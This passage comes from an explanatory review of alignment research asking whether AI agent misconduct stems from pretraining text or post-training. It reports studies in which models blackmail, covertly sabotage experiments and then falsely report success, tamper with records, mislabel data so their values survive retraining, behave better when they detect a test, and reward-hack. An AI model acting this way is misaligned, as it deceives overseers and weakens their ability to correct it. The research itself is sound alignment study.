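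These studies make it more plausible that chat training alone doesn't make an agent safe. But they mostly concern obedience to harmful requests, and a model might obey because its training as an agent rewarded it for completing tasks. The obedience would then come from post-training rather than from the model falling back on its pretraining prior.

### Right actions and better reasons

If the problem is simply a lack of relevant examples, adding them should solve it. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only the transcripts where the AI declined to take it. They then measured misconduct over three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

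| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action and better reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The resulting transcripts more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many earlier ones had ignored that option.

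In the advice dialogues, a user describes an ethical problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and isn't in any danger. The model trained on these dialogues matched the best result from the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

To make the advice dialogues, a Claude model drafted a response to each problem, then reviewed the whole conversation against part of Anthropic's published principles for Claude and rewrote its response. Without the rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

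Training on the first set of dilemmas, which closely matched the missing situation and always showed the right action, reduced misconduct by only about a third. Training on the advice dialogues nearly eliminated it, even though they were chats without tools, the same format that had supposedly left the gap. So the important gap was probably not in the format. The older chats may have contained too little about why an assistant should behave well when doing so requires a sacrifice.

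The persona selection model may explain these results. An AI that answers its email without mentioning the affair could be conscientious, or it could be a schemer who hasn't noticed the opportunity, so the example does little to distinguish the two. A careful argument against abusing private information is stronger evidence of good character. However, this explanation came after the results, and better-written responses might also help for other reasons.

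The advice data also generalised better. The model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on the dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve the audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them.

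None of this shows that the misconduct came from pretraining, because good examples can correct bad behaviour whatever its source. Training the base model on text about well-behaved AIs, before a fixed set of chat examples, also reduced misconduct. This is better evidence, but that text could also have corrected a problem that began elsewhere.

### What the newer tests still find

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models that mostly do well on the old blackmail test. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and found several kinds of misconduct:

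- Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with an experiment on another model and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros and then reported that all had gone well. Ten of the other eleven models never acted covertly, though many intervened openly without permission.
- A company founder asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
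- Claude Opus 4.5, unable to contact outsiders about a misleading safety claim, gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped to word a message to outside researchers.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would provoke failures in particular models, so the counts don't measure how the models compare or how often such failures happen in real use.

A fourth failure fits the reversion hypothesis poorly. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused either to distress other AI systems or to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%. When the researchers instead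 told the judges that the wrong label would remove the refusals, those rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

In some of their written reasoning, the judges described the correct label as harmful because of its effect on future models. Claude's post-training teaches it to refuse this kind of request, so the judges were most likely applying a trained value in a way their developer didn't want. Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1.1% to 14.4% of cases, but the comparison is weak because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. If the judges did misapply a trained value, making the pretraining prior more benevolent might not help, and a model that cares more about protecting others could even mislabel more often.

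Some of the progress on the older test may also depend on models recognising it as a test. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Traits that follow the teacher

Two research updates from 2026 give a different explanation for similar behaviour in Gemini. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of two Gemini models. On a range of safety tests, the resulting models behaved much like the finished ones, which had also been through reinforcement learning. This suggests that most of the behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. The researchers don't extend the claim to other model families.

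Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* tries to separate them. The researchers studied three behaviours in models: blackmailing, doubting that the year is really 2026, and expressing distress when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, keeping the prompts the same but taking the responses from different "teacher" models.

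When trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model blackmailed and doubted the date. When trained on Olmo 3's original responses, which came from two other companies' models, it largely did neither. Models trained on responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also broadly took on their teachers' traits. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't have fixed these traits in advance.

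The researchers then tried to identify which responses led to the blackmail. About 5% of the prompts had led to role-play in one of the two sets of responses. Training on Gemini's responses to those prompts and Olmo's responses to the rest produced blackmail, while swapping the two sources removed it. Dropping the role-play prompts had almost no effect, and a model trained on Gemini's responses to the remaining prompts still blackmailed. In another run, using Gemini's responses for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts also raised the blackmail rate. Most of the 89 were harmful or borderline requests that one of the models had refused.

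This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of reversion. General fine-tuning on Olmo's responses wasn't designed to address blackmail, so a model that always fell back on its pretraining prior there should have resorted to blackmail regardless of which teacher's responses it was trained on. But its behaviour depended on the teacher's answers to quite different prompts. The persona selection model can accommodate this result if those answers indicate which character the Assistant is. The prior then supplies the available characters, and fine-tuning selects one of them, sometimes a bad one.

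Two things weaken the case against a pretraining cause. The teacher that passed on the blackmail was itself a Gemini model, and the experiment doesn't show how that teacher learned to blackmail. Training on Olmo's responses also made the model slightly less likely to notice the opportunity for blackmail, although it was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. After identical fine-tuning on Olmo data, the Gemini base model still showed significantly more distress than the Olmo base model, so the remaining difference must come from the base models. Google DeepMind lists reversion to the prior as one possible explanation for such traits, along with responses to Gemini's own prompts that encourage frustration.

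### Accidental lessons in the data

Some odd behaviour comes even more directly from post-training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn accidental patterns in those chunks. They traced failures of Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data.

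If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 may reply that he didn't. Its training data included about 250 questions of this form with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and taught the model to reject them. The model evidently learned to reject questions of this form even when their premises were true. Researchers tested this explanation by training new versions of the model, and found that either removing the false-premise questions or adding true-premise ones with correct answers reduced the error.

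One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets has many prompts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many answers that use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model used the library 50% more often and sometimes made up the output, which lowered its accuracy. The model learned this from its fine-tuning examples, and the habit persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, although the invented output resembles what one would expect from gaps in post-training data.

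Murray and colleagues found similar failures in commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. But they couldn't inspect those models' training data, and all their tests used single questions. Their evidence is strong for particular quirks of Tülu 3, and it shows that post-training can cause surprising failures by accidentally teaching a model something. We can't tell from it whether blackmail has the same kind of cause.

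### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

"Reversion" can also mean a change caused by further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning moves them back towards their pretraining distribution. The reversion hypothesis instead concerns how a finished model behaves in an unfamiliar situation.

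Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing data. Let $D_1$ be a large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ a small alignment dataset, and l the size of a new dataset relative to $D_2$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, then adding a little new data changes them at rates related by

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

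The Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. But the theorem models training on all three datasets combined, so it leaves out their order. In practice the alignment data comes later, which could make its influence larger than its size suggests. The result also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation.

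In one experiment, Llama models were fine-tuned in three steps. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later one's, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The lower loss could simply mean that the earlier answers were easier to predict.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better scores but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models getting close to their pretraining distribution. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

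The safety of this kind of alignment is clearly fragile, but a model that gives unsafe answers after training on unsafe examples may simply have learned them from those examples, rather than returned to the base model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral data is a fairer test. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, fine-tuning on school mathematics undid most of the effect of refusal training in the standard model. That looks more like a return to the base model, though it still required new training and can't explain why a finished model would blackmail someone.

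### Separating the two sources

The best experiments change one stage of training and hold the other fixed. Pretraining and post-training explanations then lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | If the pretraining prior is the source | If post-training is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Give the scenario to the base model | It already misbehaves often | It rarely misbehaves |
| Test the model throughout post-training | Misconduct starts high and falls least where the data is thin | Misconduct starts low and rises |
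| Keep the base model and change the fine-tuning responses | Misconduct stays much the same unless the new responses address it | Misconduct follows the responses |
| Keep post-training and change the pretraining text | Misconduct changes | Misconduct stays much the same |

A base model's answer depends heavily on how the prompt frames the scene. A weak model may also fail to identify the opportunity to misbehave, as Olmo 3 usually did in the blackmail test. Researchers should use several framings and record how often the model identifies what it could do.

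Varying both pretraining and fine-tuning would be more informative than varying either alone. Suppose researchers train two base models, one with many stories of scheming AIs in its corpus and one without, then fine-tune one copy of each on responses from a good teacher and another copy on responses from a bad one. If blackmail appears only in the model with both the stories and the bad teacher, then neither stage alone caused it, and developers could prevent it by removing the stories or replacing the teacher.

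Researchers have so far done only parts of this. Google DeepMind changed the responses but hasn't tried another teacher's responses to Gemini's own prompts, which could show whether those prompts or Gemini's answers to them cause the distress. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on new documents before fine-tuning, but those models were all versions of Claude that had already finished general pretraining. A more direct test of the reversion hypothesis would change what a model learns about AI systems from the start of pretraining.

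## Pretraining text about AI systems

Much of what people write about AI describes it going wrong. Novels and films show machines that turn on their makers, and research papers discuss how an AI might deceive its developers. If a model playing an AI assistant behaves like the AIs described in its pretraining text, that text could help cause the behaviour it describes. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. By the same mechanism, text about well-behaved AIs should improve a model's conduct.

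### From descriptions to conduct

The claim depends on out-of-context learning, because a novel describes an AI in the third person, while an assistant has to act in the first. In out-of-context learning, a model learns a statement during training and later applies it in a different kind of text, with no reminder in the prompt. For instance, a model that has read that a certain chatbot always answers in German may answer in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

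In its simplest form, the claim is about counting. Suppose that in a share m of the passages about AIs in some dilemma, the AI takes the misaligned option, meaning the one that serves its own ends against its developers' wishes. Suppose also that a model playing an AI takes that option equally often. If a developer adds s synthetic passages for every natural one, the probability becomes

$$\frac{m}{1+s} \;\text{ (aligned passages)}, \qquad \frac{m+s}{1+s} \;\text{ (misaligned passages)}$$

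With m = 0.45 and s = 4, the results are 9% and 89%. Few natural passages describe any particular dilemma, so a small amount of new text could have a large effect.

### Changing the corpus from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. There were four versions:

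- The unfiltered model read the corpus as it was.
- The filtered model read a corpus without most of its text about AI. A list of words and phrases flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and other pages took its place.
- Two further models read the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one set of documents AIs behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved badly.

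The documents were based on 2,671 test questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Several language models wrote nearly 15 million documents in the form of news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each document, an AI faces a similar dilemma, takes one of the two actions and has reasons for avoiding the other. Each question had about 2,800 documents for each action. A second set of 1,503 questions, based on textbook chapters, had no matching documents.

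The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
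| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing text about AI, even though about nine times as much text was removed as added. Doing both brought the rate down to 4% in the base model and 7% after post-training.

The results don't fit the counting account well. The aligned documents lowered the rate to 9%. There were about as many misaligned documents, so on that account they should have raised the rate to around 89%, but they raised it only to 51%.

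Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered and aligned models from 36 points to 25. It didn't improve the aligned model, which Tice and colleagues attribute to their post-training data covering toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test is about deception and power-seeking.

Post-training can bring the rate of misaligned choices below 34%. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two ordinary public models of similar size, made the misaligned choice 8% and 13% of the time. Those models had much more training of other kinds, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can score well on this test without the added documents.

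The effect persisted after further harmless fine-tuning. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory would have predicted a drift back towards the base models' rates.

### Timing and cost

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the very end. Both versions used 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a tenth as much as the original run. These are the rates on the article questions, with the same prompt as before for the post-trained models:

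| When the documents appeared | Aligned documents, base | Aligned documents, post-trained | Misaligned documents, base | Misaligned documents, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Extra final stage | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

In base models, adding the documents later in training had a stronger effect in both directions. After post-training, adding them in the final stage worked as well as adding them throughout the run, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model. But synthetic text made up half of the final stage, compared with 1% in the other two versions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of concentration.

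General ability fell slightly. The average score on seven benchmarks dropped from 0.49 to 0.45 with aligned documents throughout training, and to 0.47 with either late version. Some tests showed larger drops. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.55 when the documents ran throughout. Part of this may be noise, because each condition had only one run, as each model cost about $35,000 to train.

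### What two-option questions can measure

A model that can't tell the two actions apart will choose the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to that, and this model also had the strongest tendency to favour whichever option came first. Its score may therefore reflect a failure to distinguish the actions more than misalignment. It doesn't show that ordinary web text makes a model prefer the misaligned action. The misaligned documents produced a clear preference for that action only when they came late in training.

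The aligned documents also closely resemble the test in structure, since both present an AI with a dilemma between two courses of action, and the documents make clear which one a good AI takes. The textbook questions rule out memorised answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on overlapping themes. A model could do well on both by learning that the AI in such a scenario picks the more cautious option. It might still behave badly in a long task where nobody lays out the options.

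Other tests in the paper suggest the effect is fairly narrow. The aligned documents barely changed the base model's scores on five broad personality traits. They did lower its scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

Two sets of fictional stories also did much worse than the synthetic documents. One set rewrote classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and loyal AI companion. Most of the text in the stories was plot and scenery, and their dilemmas were less similar to those in the test. Either difference could explain the worse results.

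The documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

### A test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes experiments with the same documents on a much more capable model, similar to the small commercial reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, the researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

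They tested the models at three distances from the documents:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining* | The expected order: aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Seven chat tests, including deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use | Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar scores on five |
| Agent tests, including covert rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference on average |

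Even on the two-option questions, the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and they were smaller still on the textbook set.

On the chat tests, both document-trained models did at least as well as the model with no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. The two document-trained models scored similarly on these tests, except that the aligned documents worked better on a blackmail scenario and the misaligned ones worked better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term welfare. On the agent tests, the model trained on aligned documents had the best score on two and the worst on another.

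These results suggest that good stories about AI are not enough by themselves to produce a good agent. The documents could still help in a normal product, because a normal product also has safety training, and the documents might change what a model learns from it.

### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's constitution is a public description of how its Claude models should act and why. In Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write documents about the constitution, along with stories in which an AI lives up to it. They trained a base model on this text and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. With a large set of both documents and stories, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model fine-tuned only on the chats. The stories weren't about blackmail or threatened shutdowns.

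Some of the stories were meant to show good mental health. An AI in them might set a boundary with a user, or stay calm in a difficult conversation, while the narration described its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories, or 30 million tokens, reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

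The format of the text also mattered. When the researchers turned the same documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values, the model recalled the constitution less well and invented more details. Their explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model to absorb facts from documents, whereas a chat may teach it only that the assistant talks confidently about its values.

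The experimental models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about Claude's values also blackmailed less often, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to recite a constitution without following it. But this is a correlation between models that differed in other ways, including the amount of text. The models also answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", so they hadn't fully identified themselves with the character in the documents.

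The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness exercises. Smaller Claude models trained on the documents started out better than those that weren't and stayed better, though the reward encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### Model spec midtraining

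A small set of good examples usually fits more than one principle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose that synthetic documents can determine which principle a model learns. They train the model on documents that discuss its model spec (a statement of intended behaviour, like Anthropic's constitution) before fine-tuning it on examples.

In one demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same chats, in which an assistant states cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might hold these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. Before the fine-tuning, one copy was trained on a spec giving the first explanation, and the other on a spec giving the second. The copy trained on the affordability spec later preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more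 pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

The method also worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains why fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They used 41 million tokens of documents about it, followed by fine-tuning on single-turn conversations that followed the spec. They then tested the models as email agents facing replacement, with opportunities to leak company data or endanger an employee:

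| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. The documents also let the models reach the same performance with 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, the Qwen3 model without documents caught up. Both versions were then near zero, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference.

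Explaining the rules in the spec also helped. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time when the spec listed only rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed, and 2% when the spec explained the values behind the rules.

This spec directly addresses self-preservation, and in the agent tests an AI faces the threat of replacement. The tests therefore have a similar subject to the training data, despite their very different format.

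### How easily later training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of such methods in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their main setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter with rules about fairness and qualifications or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one of these policies, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both policies picked the same crew.

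On new cases where the policies disagreed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. This supports the basic finding of Li and colleagues. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the other policy reduced charter-following from 90% to 13% and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the model that now followed the charter only 13% of the time still described and endorsed it about as often as before.

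The method also worked less well for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described those rules without showing anyone apply them.

In one comparison, the advantage from the charter documents was 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. In a version with reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

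Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. For a trait T, such as a preference for affordable things, they calculated

$$T_{\text{docs+cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{docs}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

This value is positive if the documents and the cheese training together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Across two traits and six models, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Often the documents made the model more pro-American or more thrifty regardless of what it learned about cheese.

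The agent result held up better. The released Qwen2.5 model trained on both documents and conversations misbehaved 3% of the time, compared with 48% for the one trained only on conversations. When the researchers trained their own versions with 2% of the conversations contradicting the spec, the documents still helped but didn't prevent a large increase in misconduct, which rose from 6% to 31% with documents and from 44% to 65% without.

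*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives another reason why documents can fail. The researchers wanted to prevent a known form of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks behaves worse in general. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed cheating, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A similar message in the prompt during training prevented the problem.

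In the same setup, documents worked when they linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had no reason to associate with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. If so, teaching a model what a newly named assistant values should be easier than breaking a link between AI and scheming that thousands of novels have formed.

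### Why the studies disagree

The main experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | Model | Added text | Later training | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens of AI dilemmas | Chat and preference training, with some safety data | Similar dilemmas, two options | 34% to 9% |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens of the same documents | Reasoning, no safety data | Chats and agent tasks | None consistent |
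| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Constitution documents and stories | Ordinary chats | Blackmail as an agent | 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 41 million tokens about a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Misconduct as an agent | 68% to 5%, 54% to 7% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the conflict, because the method worked on Claude models and the charter documents steered a 110-billion-parameter model. Nor does the amount of text, since Li and colleagues used about an eighth as much as OpenAI.

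The type of document may matter more. The dilemmas show various fictional AIs making a choice, whereas the constitution and spec documents describe a whole character and the reasons for its conduct. Many of the constitution and spec documents are also about a named assistant that later training can build on. But fiction by itself can't be the problem, because stories helped Claude, although they failed on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have been unable to generalise from a long plot. The two sets of stories also differed in content, and the Claude experiments mixed theirs with other documents.

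Later training is probably the most important difference. In the experiments with a clear benefit for agents, the next training stage either demonstrated the conduct that the documents described or at least didn't work against it. OpenAI's model instead went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. When the trading experiments changed the later training but kept the documents fixed, the effect shrank in the same way. A direct test would repeat OpenAI's experiment with harmlessness exercises added to the reinforcement learning.

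How closely the tests resemble the documents also explains part of the pattern, because OpenAI's gaps shrank as the tests became less similar to them. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because blackmail, the test on which Anthropic reported its large improvement, is one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's aligned and misaligned documents led to different results. Good conduct may carry over to a familiar scene of an AI under threat but not to agent work in general.

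### The argument that pretraining matters little

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, has had to answer the complaint that its stories might teach models to misbehave. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values.

The group's main evidence is that AI assistants don't act like science fiction robots. Claude behaves much as its developers intended in post-training, and even its unwanted habits, such as flattery, mostly come from what that training rewarded. The group expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as reinforcement learning on difficult tasks takes up more of the computation. A model that succeeds at thousands of such tasks may come to value success itself and treat rules as obstacles, even if it has never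 read fiction about AI.

The essay also discusses a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic. Training a Claude model on documents claiming that Claude often cheats on its tasks made it cheat more, but almost any later training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. A single story is also a tiny fraction of the training data, since a scenario of 10,000 tokens makes up one part in 50 million of a 500-billion-token corpus.

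The point about single stories is convincing, but it doesn't apply to a developer who adds billions of tokens on purpose. AI Futures Project accepts this in its essay, arguing that if self-fulfilling misalignment is real, companies could filter out the bad stories or add a million good ones. Tice and colleagues later tried both, and their models still differed after identical post-training, which is the best evidence against the claim that pretraining hardly matters.

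The amount of computation spent on training data is also a poor measure of its influence. In the trading experiments, 164 fine-tuning examples had more influence than 190 million tokens of documents. This supports the essay's conclusion about post-training but not its reasoning, because training on those examples took almost no computation.

A reader's comment below the essay raises what amounts to the reversion hypothesis as an objection, and suggests that chatbots which encourage users' delusions resemble literary flatterers such as Iago. This is a weak example, because preference training already explains flattery more simply. But an assistant's good behaviour in everyday chats isn't evidence against the hypothesis itself.

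Neither side has evidence about the case that worries AI Futures Project most, a capable agent that seeks power because power is useful for its tasks. Filtering the pretraining corpus could help identify the cause of such behaviour. If a model that had read almost nothing about scheming AIs still sought power after reinforcement learning, imitating stories about them couldn't be the reason.

### Whether bad examples help

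One result in the first table conflicts with the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining was the worst of the four before post-training. Afterwards, however, it made the misaligned choice 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model and 28% for the filtered one.

Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025), which dealt with toxic text. Under this explanation, a model that sees a lot of undesirable text early on forms a clearer internal representation of it, which gives post-training something specific to suppress. OpenAI offers a similar explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes led to better behaviour than aligned ones. The same idea would also help explain why filtering did less than adding good examples. The aligned documents often describe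 an AI that considers a bad option and rejects it, whereas a model trained on filtered text has barely encountered that option.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from one training run, and that model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain the drop. When the misaligned documents came only at the end, the post-trained models had higher misalignment rates (42% and 43%) than the unfiltered one. So if misaligned documents help at all, their timing matters.

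In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of pretraining data in very small models. They invented a language of short personal profiles with rules such as "anyone called Bob is a builder". They pretrained some models with rule-breaking sentences at a constant rate of 40% and others at a rate that rose from 5% to 80%, keeping the total amount of rule-breaking the same. All the models were then fine-tuned on correct sentences only.

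When the models wrote freely, both groups did equally well and almost never broke a rule. But when a prompt named Bob and asked for a job, the models that had seen mostly correct sentences first were less likely to get it wrong. In a second experiment, models learned two copying tasks and were then trained to refuse one. Those that had learned the tasks at the same time began refusing both, while those that had learned mainly one and then the other refused more selectively. Measurements inside the networks showed that learning the tasks in sequence had stored them in more separate parts of the model, so fine-tuning could change one without disturbing the other.

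Both groups in the profile experiment saw the same number of bad sentences, so the result shows an effect of order and doesn't show that bad examples are useful. The best order was good text first and bad text last, which is close to the arrangement that left the 6.9-billion-parameter models hardest to correct. Differences in fine-tuning content may explain why the results differ. The small models were fine-tuned on the same rules that the bad sentences had broken, whereas the larger models' post-training covered toxic language and dangerous requests, which did little to address the deception and power-seeking in the documents they had just been trained on.

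## Whether reweighted pretraining can replace post-training

The model that Tice and colleagues trained on aligned documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time before post-training and 9% of the time after it. If post-training adds so little, perhaps developers could skip it. The strongest argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The wanted conduct is already in the corpus, or developers can write it in.
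2. Developers can give that text enough weight without harming the model's other abilities.
3. A prompt then reliably calls up the conduct in use.
4. Later training for skills such as coding doesn't undo it.
5. The model can cope with its own mistakes without ever training on its own output.

Theory doesn't rule out replacing post-training with reweighted pretraining, since training on text weighted by reward has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Full replacement would mean deploying a model straight after pretraining on a general mix of text, with only a prompt to guide it. A developer who ends pretraining with a stage of pure chat demonstrations is still doing post-training, because that stage is supervised fine-tuning.

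### Writing the conduct into the corpus

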